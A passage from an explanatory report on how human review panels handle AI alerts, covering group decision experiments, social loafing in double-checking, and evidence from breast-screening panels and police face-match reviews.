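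The speakers in the transcript also confirmed each other's shared facts, which could have made those facts seem more credible. Faulmüller and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the speakers' shared facts favoured a different candidate from the one the participant preferred. In another, they removed the conversational format. The bias persisted in both experiments. They estimate that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members exchanged every fact and coordinated perfectly.

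An alert can create such a first preference before a reviewer has read anything else. If it does, listing all the evidence will help the panel less than the sampling formula suggests, because members will judge each item against a view they already hold.

### Trading verdicts before facts

Groups can also skip the evidence and negotiate over opinions. Brodbeck and colleagues describe a study by Gigone and Hastie in which groups made an average of 36 similar decisions in 56 minutes, or about one every 93 seconds. The groups combined their members' opinions and, in Gigone and Hastie's words, "paid little attention to anything else." A panel working through a long queue of alerts could easily do the same.

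Opinions do harm partly by distracting people from the facts. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, gave some participants false information about what the other group members preferred. These participants then paid less attention to the facts exchanged. According to Nicholson and colleagues, 28% of them solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those told nothing about the others' preferences. Learning the preferences hurt even when one of them was correct.

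The pattern also appeared in face-to-face groups. Of the groups instructed to exchange facts before preferences, 40% found the answer, compared with only 7% of those that exchanged preferences first. Most group discussions seem to start with preferences. Mojzisch puts the share at 90% in a British Psychological Society article.

An alert resembles a preference announced before the meeting. If reviewers treat it like a colleague's opinion, it will probably make them pay less attention to the file and to each other. This is an inference, because these experiments used only human preferences, but it fits the INSEAD finding that early advice from an algorithm reduced the effort teams put into reasoning together.

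### Groups that start out divided

Starting with members who disagreed didn't help groups choose A. Stasser and Titus expected that if early agreement cuts discussion short, disagreement would prolong it, and they tested a version in which two members' facts favoured B and the other two members' facts favoured C. Of those groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose members' facts all favoured B, a difference that could be due to chance.

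Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the idea more directly by forming groups according to members' preferences. Students played an airline's selection committee choosing a pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good qualities and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student received only some of these facts, which made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. The experimenters recorded everyone's first choice, then put the students in groups of three.

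| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 42 | 62% |
| Any (all members had all the facts) | 19 | 100% |

Groups did better when members initially disagreed, even if all of them were wrong. The difference is barely statistically significant, but the discussions suggest why it might be real. Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One unanimous group exchanged preferences and chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. Whether members split two to one or each preferred a different candidate made no clear difference to the result.

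An alert usually offers only two verdicts, so when a panel disagrees, at least one member is right. Disagreement among people who are all wrong can help only when there are more options, as when radiologists must decide whether a dark patch is a clot, a tumour or a flaw in the image. For a choice between confirming and rejecting an alert, the comparison between 7% and 62% is more relevant, though that gap combines the effect of disagreement with the effect of having someone argue for the right answer.

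It is also a gap between groups that differed in their members. The experimenters could not randomly decide who would prefer the best candidate, and people who saw past misleading facts on their own may have been better at the task. Even so, the result points to a cost of showing everyone the alert first. If it moves all three reviewers to the same opinion before they meet, it removes the disagreement that would have made them look harder. (Asking someone to pretend to disagree may not have the same effect.)

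### A chatbot on the selection committee

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) reports a closely related experiment, in which 215 students in 81 teams worked on a version of the pilot-selection problem. Some teams could consult "Alex", a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those available now. In one condition, Alex had all 40 facts about the candidates and recommended the right one. In another, it took the place of a third team member, had only that person's share of the facts, and recommended a wrong candidate. The teams knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

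| | Three people, no AI | Three people, AI with all the facts | Two people, AI with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | n/a | 79% | 41% |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |

The fully informed AI almost eliminated the imbalance between shared and private facts. On the researchers' index, where 50% means a team covered both kinds equally, teams with this AI scored 51% and teams without an AI scored 60%. Teams with the partly informed AI also scored 60%. They mentioned more private facts than teams without an AI, but also more shared ones, and their decisions were no better.

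In the teams with the partly informed AI, neither person had seen some of the AI's facts, so nobody could confirm them. The teams spent a lot of time on these facts and more often asked the AI to repeat its information, but they questioned it more and trusted it less. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people were wary of AI claims that no human could confirm, and returned to their own first choices. Eight of these teams chose the best candidate, and each had a member who had preferred that candidate from the start.

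The wariness was partly justified, since this AI always recommended the wrong candidate. But the facts it gave were true, and the teams needed them. Most teams rejected the bad recommendation without making good use of the evidence, and often chose a different wrong candidate. A review panel could make the same mistake if it rejected a false alert and also ignored a useful measurement that came with it.

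The experiment can't show that better discussion caused the better decisions, because the AI that had all the facts also gave the right answer, and teams could succeed just by accepting it. The teams with the partly informed AI also had only two people, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's information. Alert software is probably more like the partly informed AI. It may have analysed the scan or the photograph without any information about the patient's history or the faulty camera. Yet reviewers who have seen it succeed hundreds of times may trust it far more than these students trusted a chatbot they had just started using.

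### When everyone has read the same file

Hidden profiles may have little to do with alerts, because reviewers normally work from one case file. If they have all read it, they have no private facts to pool. The experiments partly support this. Groups whose members all had the full information chose the best candidate 83% of the time in one study and 100% of the time in the other.

But reviewers who have the same file may notice different things in it. Suppose a detail is buried in a long file, and each of three reviewers has an independent 30% chance of spotting it. At least one will spot it 66% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases only one will. The detail is then private in practice, although it was on everyone's screen. A heat map makes sure all three see the region it highlights, so the evidence for the alert remains shared. Reviewers may also know things that aren't in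 the file, as did the reviewer who had phoned the shop.

Even when Stasser and Titus gave every member of a group all the facts, members remembered fewer of the winning candidate's bad points after the discussion than before it. Stasser and Titus suggest that members had too much to keep in mind and coped by concentrating on facts that supported the favourite. This did little damage because the favourite was usually the best candidate. But if an alert led a panel to favour the wrong verdict, the same habit could make members more likely to forget the evidence against it.

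The objection is much stronger when case files are short. In the reoffending experiment, every group member saw the same eight facts about each defendant on one screen, so unshared facts can explain little of the groups' extra deference to COMPAS. A group that settled a disagreement by accepting COMPAS's prediction was negotiating over verdicts, which people can do even when there is little to read.

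## What happens to checking when responsibility is shared

Panel members can only pool what they have noticed, and they may look less carefully because they know others are looking too. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Suppose two police officers must both confirm a face match. The first glances at the similarity score, assumes the second will compare the faces properly, and signs. The second assumes the same about the first. Both have agreed with the machine without checking the match, and conformity isn't the cause, because neither knows what the other thinks.

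Drawing on a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams, *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that people loaf more when nobody can judge their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. Reviewers who all read the same file duplicate each other's work by design, and accurate software may seem like a co-worker who performs well.

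### What a second checker should add

A second checker should reduce the number of false alerts that a panel accepts. If two reviewers each miss 30% of false alerts, and do so independently, both will miss only 9%. The panel will also miss only 9% if it rejects every alert that either reviewer identifies as false.

The second reviewer helps until each person's catch rate falls from 70% of false alerts to about 45%, at which point the pair misses 30%, the same as one careful person. But reviewers tend to miss the same things, because some errors are hard for everyone and a heat map draws everyone's attention to the same place. The table shows the effect of a moderate overlap (a correlation of 0.3 between their misses) and of loafing that makes each reviewer catch a quarter fewer false alerts.

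| | Each reviewer misses | Second reviewer misses, of those the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, independent | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Careful, overlapping | 30% | 51% | 15% |
| Loafing, independent | 47.5% | 47.5% | 23% |
| Loafing, overlapping | 47.5% | 63% | 30% |

Loafing and overlap each leave the pair with some advantage, but together they remove it.

Adding more people can make checking less reliable. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied security at nuclear sites. He supposed that each extra person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, and one person alone catches 70% of errors, two people together would catch 80%, three 78% and four only 68%.

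The effect of loafing also depends on the voting rule. If loafing cut the share of false alerts that each of three reviewers catches from 70% to 52.5%, a majority vote would reject only 54% of them, compared with 70% for one careful person working alone. If a single objection were enough to reject an alert, the same reviewers would reject 89%. So loafing can cause drift without any social pressure, but mainly on panels where one person who has found the problem can't convince the others.

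### Pairs monitoring a simulated chemical plant

Skitka's flight-simulator study could not show whether its pairs loafed, because nobody measured how often each person checked the instruments. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin built a task that recorded this. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies and opening valves to change the coolant. They also monitored an automated system that reported the state of each reaction chamber and proposed an action. To check a report, they had to click on two readings, and had five seconds to begin before the next chamber appeared.

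In their 2016 experiment, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave this task to 36 people, nearly all students. Some worked alone. The others shared the monitoring in pairs, with a wall between the partners and no talking allowed. The researchers told each pair that only the team's performance would count, and that neither partner would know when the other had found an error.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, while those with a partner each checked 85. Together, partners covered 125. If both had checked independently at the solo rate, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore roughly halved the benefit of adding a second person.

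Pairs' remaining advantage of 13 reports could be due to chance, and the researchers conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment with only about nine pairs could easily have missed a real gain. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked but not how many errors they would have missed. But the trend over time is worrying. Pairs lost most of their early lead within 48 minutes, as people working alone began checking more and people with partners began checking slightly less.

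People who shared the task did not report feeling less motivated or less liable for the result than those working alone, so asking reviewers whether they are still being careful may reveal very little.

### Feedback for each person

An earlier experiment with a similar task found that people who shared monitoring checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, assigned 46 people to work alone, to share the monitoring, or to share it knowing that the researchers would track each person's performance and report it back. People who shared the task without this feedback checked less than both other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure.

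In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) compared teams with individuals in two experiments. Some people with partners believed that only the team's performance would count. They made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than those of one person working alone. Others, who expected individual feedback after the experiment, checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

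Two people can still find more failures than one, even if each finds 25% fewer than they would alone. If people alone found 70% of failures, two partners working independently at the reduced rate would together find 77%. The pair would only match one person working alone if that person found about 89%. Either the solo participants found that many, or partners missed many of the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain.

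The result with feedback is more useful for designing a panel. Participants expected the feedback only after they had finished, so it couldn't have taught them to do the task better. Expecting it must have made them try harder. The result also shows that having a partner isn't harmful in itself, since the same arrangement helped once people expected to learn their own results.

### Checking after someone else has signed

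Panel members often review a case one after another, so the second reviewer can see that the first has approved it. Cymek and Manzey tested this order in 2022, in a task where two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. According to Cymek and colleagues, the second checkers could see that the first made almost no errors. They checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

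Part of this is a reasonable response to having little left to find. In the earlier example of 100 alerts, ten of them false, suppose the first reviewer rejects seven of the false ones and nothing else. The second reviewer receives 93 alerts, only three of them false, so each careful check is about a third as likely to find a mistake as the first reviewer's was. The remaining three are probably also the hardest to spot.

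Someone who reviews an AI alert alone is already a second checker, because the machine checked first. Cymek and colleagues tested this situation by having 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. Half the students worked alone. The rest believed that a robot arm named Panda had already inspected each board and marked its defects in red. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but Panda missed five defects in the last quarter.

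Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. The difference appears to be statistically significant only on a one-sided test, so it is suggestive. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it students had examined. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and reported similar effort.

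This suggests that students with the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. Skitka's study had left open whether people never looked at their instruments or looked and discounted them. A third possibility is that they looked without paying attention. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through. This is hard to distinguish from automation bias in one person, and the circuit-board results fit either description. In an earlier experiment, people filled gift bags alone or with a robot or human partner. Their performance did not differ, although they reported making the least effort with the robot.

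Keeping the checks separate may help. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to find trains on the wrong route. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People who check together can loaf, but they can also influence each other, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from effort. Separation alone isn't enough, because partners behind a wall still loafed in the Berlin experiments.

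### Do professionals loaf?

Real accountability might prevent loafing, since a nurse who gives the wrong dose can harm a child, while students in a simulated chemical plant have little at stake. But laboratory experiments may also underestimate the problem, because participants know that researchers are watching. A researcher from the circuit-board experiment told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that motivation tends to drop much more during long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback.

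Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran the best test with professionals in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* They asked 82 nurses from two children's hospitals to prepare and give simulated doses with planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair where the two checked every step separately. The last column below shows what the pairs would have found if each nurse had caught errors at the solo rate and missed them independently.

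| | Errors found alone | Errors found in pairs | Expected from two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, pairs achieved about half of the expected gain. Experienced nurses came close to the full gain, while less experienced nurses gained nothing, and their slightly worse result in pairs could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses also found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which is direct evidence of loafing. The trial doesn't show why experience made such a difference, but it shows that professional status alone doesn't prevent loafing.

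*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found that pairs of nurses detected more errors than single nurses in a simulated emergency, though many errors still went undetected.

The benefit is harder to find outside simulations. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 hospital studies and rated three as good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether staff followed the policy. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies outside healthcare, none of which showed that two people detected errors better than one. Several of the nine used aviation or chemical-plant tasks,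 so the review probably overlaps with the experiments described above and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), by the nurse trial's lead author, describes double-checking on real wards. Observers in a children's hospital watched nurses give more than 5,100 doses, most of which required an independent double-check. Only 1% of the checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they went, and double-checking was not associated with lower error rates. When an American pediatric intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs, errors and deaths did not increase over 40 months.

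Westbrook argues that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion. The field evidence supports this for double-checking as nurses usually do it, but independent checks were too rare to provide much evidence about them. The nurses in the trial said that independent checks weren't feasible on busy wards, and the checks added about five minutes to each set of medications. For AI alerts, the ordinary ward check may be the closer comparison, since a reviewer who starts with the machine's answer has also been told what to expect.

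Staff may also skip much of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants carried out a median of one of the seven double-check steps. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons for skipping checks, and notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Telling people to be more careful would fix few of these problems.

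Individual feedback looks more promising, but it has rarely been tested at work. Zhao and colleagues found some studies in which ongoing feedback, or audits using barcode records, led nurses to follow the procedure more often. These evaluations were few and inconsistent, and nurses can follow a procedure and still miss errors. A review panel could similarly record who opened which file and for how long, but the students inspecting circuit boards would have passed that test while missing defects. A better measure would be how many false alerts each reviewer catches. Organisations often never learn which alerts were false, so they might have to mix in test alerts whose answers they already know.

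## When panels overrule or discount the machine

In breast-cancer screening, panels often reject most of the alerts that come from software alone. If panel members conformed and put in less effort, false alerts should pass easily. Screening programmes also record which women turn out to have cancer, so they offer some of the best evidence on whether the panels' scepticism is justified.

### Consensus discussions in Stockholm

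In Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm added AI software as a third independent reader that could also flag a case for discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues analysed what the panels did with each kind of flag. Together, the three readers flagged 5,489 of 54,991 women, and the panels recalled 1,348.

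| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28.3 |

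(The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, five more than the published total, which is too small a gap to matter.)

Panels recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by a single radiologist. Yet twice as many cancers were found per flag when only the AI had flagged the woman. With 19 cancers against nine, the AI's advantage could be due to chance, but its lone flags are unlikely to have been much worse than a radiologist's.

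The contrast is much sharper where two readers agreed. Panels recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI and one radiologist than of those flagged by two radiologists, yet found nearly seven times as many cancers per woman flagged in the first group. Missed cancers are unlikely to explain the difference in cancers found. For cancer to have been equally common in both groups, the panels would have had to miss about 52 cancers among the 269 women flagged by two radiologists but not recalled.

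The panels gave weight to the AI's flag, but less than to a second radiologist's. The recall rate was 24 percentage points higher when the AI had also flagged a case flagged by one radiologist, and 25 points higher when it had also flagged a case flagged by two. A second radiologist's flag was associated with an increase of 43 or 44 points, depending on whether the AI had flagged the case. Yet the AI's flag was the stronger sign of cancer. Cases with an AI flag yielded about 20 times as many cancers as similar cases without one, while a second radiologist's flag was associated with a tripling of the yield.

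This looks like algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as a person's. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* quotes Dembrower and colleagues as concluding that the results suggest "a differential reliance on decision support", depending on whether the support came from the AI or a fellow radiologist. They add that this may lead trials to underestimate what AI can do for screening.

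### Why a higher yield does not prove distrust

Panels can apply the same standard to AI flags and radiologist flags and still find cancer at very different rates among the women they recall. Of the women recalled after only the AI flagged them, 22% had cancer, against 3.4% of those recalled after only one radiologist did, but this gap alone doesn't establish that panels set too high a standard for the AI.

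A panel can apply the same standard to AI and radiologist flags and still find cancer in different proportions of the women it recalls. Suppose it recalls every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 2%. Among 1,000 women the AI flagged, 40 have a 25% chance of cancer and the rest are plainly healthy. The panel recalls 40 and finds ten cancers, a yield of 25%. Among 1,000 women a radiologist flagged, 20 have a 25% chance, 100 have a 2% chance, and the rest are plainly healthy. The panel recalls 120 and finds seven cancers, a yield of about 6%. The yields differ because the radiologist flagged more borderline cases.

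Something similar may have happened in Stockholm. Panels could safely have dismissed most of the AI's false alerts if the alerts had easily recognized harmless causes. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the signs on the mammograms may have been subtler in some cases, which could explain part of the difference even if the panels didn't distrust the AI.

Before a panel reviewed an AI-only flag, two radiologists had read the mammogram and passed it, which was good evidence against cancer. Panels found cancer in about 7% of all the cases the AI flagged, but in 1% of those that neither radiologist had flagged. If panels had confirmed every AI-only flag, they would have recalled at least 1,800 more women, most of them healthy.

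We don't yet know how many of those 1,800 women had a cancer that the panels dismissed. If even one in a hundred did, the panels missed 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 they found. Finding out requires following the women for years.

### Following the women whom panels did not recall

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary screening by two human readers with a version in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. It used old mammograms from two London screening centres, where outcomes were known for the 39 months after each scan. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then settled the disputed cases, and at one centre they reviewed every case that either reader had flagged.

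The pairs overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had flagged a healthy woman. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or developed it by their next screening. About 96% of these decisions were therefore right, but a panel that dismissed alerts at random would have scored almost as well, because nearly all the flagged women were healthy. A better test is whether the pairs dismissed a smaller share of flags when the woman had cancer. The table gives the share of flagged women whom the pairs decided not to recall, calculated from the study's figures before and after review.

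| Outcome for the woman | Flagged by either of two humans | Flagged by a human or the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the original screening found | 7% | 7% |
| Cancer that appeared later | 59% | 75% |
| No cancer | 60% | 73% |

The pairs rarely made mistakes on cancers that the original screening had found. They dismissed flags on cancers that appeared later about as often as flags on healthy women, whether or not an AI was involved, so their review did almost nothing to separate these two groups. They were also stricter with the AI, equally so for healthy women and for women who would develop cancer.

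The panels' strictness removed most of the AI's main advantage, which was finding cancers early. Before review, screening with the AI flagged about a third of the cancers that were diagnosed later, compared with about 14% for two humans. After review, it flagged about 8%, compared with 6% for two humans. In a larger study of the same software, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) estimated that replacing the second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7%, but they made that estimate before any panel had reviewed the flags. Warren and colleagues, whose study included panel review, found no reliable difference in detection.

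Some of the "correct" AI flags did not deserve to survive, however. Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's markings with the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 overruled cases. In 36, the software had marked the wrong place. A reader who looks at a box around healthy tissue and dismisses it has judged the box correctly, even if the woman has a cancer elsewhere. In 24 cases the software had marked the cancer and nothing else, and in another 20 it had marked the cancer along with at least one false lead. (The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the software had found one and missed another.)

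The readers had reasons to doubt the software. It could not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, as the readers could, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years is less worrying. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the cases reviewed with the AI. The software also drew boxes without giving a score or a reason. Afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Over half thought it unreliable on calcifications (small mineral deposits that are usually harmless) or on women with earlier images.

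### Panels that act on half the alerts, and on almost none

German radiologists gave an AI's alerts more credit in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" alert that appears only after a radiologist has called a mammogram normal, if the software rates it as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspect area, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. If either reader finds a case suspicious, it goes to a conference of at least three radiologists.

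The software showed 2,233 of these alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%). The conferences recalled 541 of the accepted cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net cases, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms the software had not classified.

In Derby, by contrast, a panel dismissed nearly all the software alerts it reviewed. AuntMinnieEurope describes an evaluation by Shama Puri and colleagues at a screening unit there. Software read 9,547 mammograms in the background after the usual two human readers, and flagged 1,135 women whom those readers had passed. The panel reviewed these cases and recalled one woman, who turned out to be healthy.

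| | Stockholm | Germany | Derby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,886 | 2,233 | 1,135 |
| Share of screened women | 3.4% | 0.9% | 11.9% |
| Recalled | 4.6% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Cancers found per 100 alerts | 1.0 | 9.1 | 0 |

People acted more often on alerts that were more selective, as sensible panels should. But the cancer figures can't confirm that the panels were being sensible, because a panel finds cancer only in women it recalls. The German alerts also aren't quite comparable with the others. The other radiologist had sometimes flagged the case already, so some of the recalls would have happened without the alert. Radiologists in Germany also chose whether to use the software, and those who did may have been more inclined to trust it.

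Derby's panel had good reason to doubt the software, which flagged 13.6% of all women for recall, more than four times the human rate, and missed eight of the 91 cancers found in the period. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* attributes much of the over-flagging to the software's lack of training on earlier mammograms. Still, if cancers had been as common among the women only the software flagged as panels found them to be in Stockholm, there would have been about 11 to find. Either Derby's alerts were much less accurate than Stockholm's, or the panel dismissed real cancers. British women attend screening every three years, so cancers missed in the winter of 2023–24 would often not be found until about 2027.

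Another British programme had a better experience with AI. In Aberdeen, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, routine screening found cancer in 106 of 10,889 women, and doctors diagnosed 11 more with support from AI. But accuracy varies widely between programmes. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone. They estimated that it had an average 89% chance of rating a woman with cancer as more suspicious than a healthy one, but would expect anything from 73% to 96% in a new setting. A panel therefore can't use results from elsewhere to decide how far to trust its own software.

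### Resisting alerts but trusting silence

People who resist a machine's alerts may still rely on it when it raises none. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment by Adnan Taib and colleagues that tracked readers' eyes as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of them. Readers caught 71% of those cancers without the AI but only 39% with it. Their eye movements suggested they searched less thoroughly when using the AI.

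In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something on a healthy woman's mammogram. Oddly, these false marks made readers more accurate. They correctly cleared 39% of the women when the marks were on screen and 21% when they were not.

The scores shown beside the marks may explain why. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* includes an example in which the software marked a healthy woman's mammogram in three places but rated the chance of cancer at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they worked without AI, but only two did when they saw those scores. The researchers counted this as a false alarm, but readers may have found the scores mildly reassuring. Readers also saw every case without AI first, so practice could account for some of the change.

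Taib's readers worked alone, but an earlier study found a similar pattern in consensus discussions. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two read each case separately, and a pair then discussed the flagged cases. Six weeks later they repeated the exercise, this time seeing scores and markings from a version of the software used in ScreenTrustCAD as they read.

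With the AI, the share of cancers that led to a recall fell from 81% to 75%, and the share of healthy women the readers correctly passed rose from 67% to 86%. The readers changed a suspicious verdict to a normal one 168 times and a normal verdict to a suspicious one only six times. They had initially flagged far more women than the software did, so most disagreements could only push them toward "normal". Some of those changes were harmful, as the panels missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed without it.

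So the same software had little influence in Stockholm when it alone flagged a case, but considerable influence when its scores were visible from the start. Even a panel that is good at rejecting false alerts could easily miss the second effect if it meets only when there is an alert.

German panels sometimes overruled the software when it labelled a mammogram "normal". In PRAIM, it gave this label to the least suspicious mammograms. Among women screened with its help, 8,032 went to a conference despite the label. The conferences recalled 1,905 of them and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. The panels' scepticism benefited those 20 women but led to unnecessary tests for many others.

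### When the AI has an equal vote

Screening software can flag a mammogram but has no vote on the panel's final decision. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when an AI does have a vote, with the same formal power as two human colleagues. In each of ten groups, two English teachers from Chinese schools and universities joined an AI called AESER to rank three student essays. The three group members scored the essays separately, presented their rankings, discussed them for up to 15 minutes and voted. A trained model produced AESER's scores and explanations, while a hidden researcher controlled when it spoke.

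The teachers valued AESER's input and thought it could make the result fairer and more objective, but they treated it as secondary. AESER could not process their arguments or build on what others had said, so it contributed little as the discussion moved on. It had an equal vote but less influence than the teachers, and under majority rule its vote could decide a question only when the two teachers disagreed.

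The researchers had also softened the AI's tone. People in early trials had found it "very aggressive", as if it were reading out the correct answer, so the final version expressed doubt whenever the model's confidence was low. That may have made the AI easier to discount. The study was small, relied on interviews and observation, and had no comparison with teachers working alone, so it can't show whether groups discounted the AI more than individuals would. Zheng and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a simulated agent's recommendations, true or not, significantly influenced a student group's decision.

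A modern language model could follow the discussion, answer objections and change its vote, so it might have much more influence. Most alert software is closer to AESER. For example, if a radiologist says that a spot marked on a mammogram has looked the same for six years, the software can't respond, and the objection stands unless a colleague defends the alert.

### Police officers and face matches

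Police officers reviewing face matches were less sceptical than the screening panels. For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six deployments of cameras that compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. When the software found a match, officers in a control room discussed it and decided whether to have colleagues on the street stop the person.

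The officers rejected 16 of 42 matches as not credible and acted on the other 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and checked their identities, and 14 were the wrong person.

Nobody checked the 16 people whose matches the officers had rejected. If all of those matches were false too, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or roughly half. That would be far better than accepting every alert, but the officers still stopped more innocent people than wanted ones. Fussey and Murray describe inconsistent adjudication and a "presumption to intervene". The trials had no officers deciding alone, so we can't tell from them whether discussion helped or hurt. The software is also old, so its accuracy is a poor guide to current systems. The practice has since grown enormously. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) reports that more than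 3 million people were scanned in London in a year.

### What made the screening panels sceptical

The screening panels differed in several ways from the groups that followed COMPAS, and no experiment has separated the causes.

In Stockholm, two radiologists had already independently read a mammogram as normal before the panel discussed a flag raised only by the AI. With two readings against one, a simple majority scheme would predict a rejection. A rejection also fits the finding by Schultze and colleagues that pairs give outside advice less weight than individuals do once they have formed a view. By contrast, the groups judging defendants saw COMPAS's answer before forming any opinion of their own.

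Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice may protect a panel more than it protects one person, because two independent readings that agree are probably harder to abandon than one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists working alone followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they still abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 34%.

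Expertise may help reviewers overrule the machine, but it is not enough by itself. The readers in Warren and colleagues' study had an average of 13.5 years' experience and could point to features of the image when they disagreed with the software. The online workers judging defendants had no such background. Puri and colleagues worry that less experienced readers would recall too many women if they led the reviews in Derby. But senior radiologists in Pesapane's experiment still went wrong in about one manipulated case in six, even with heat maps to help them judge the advice, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

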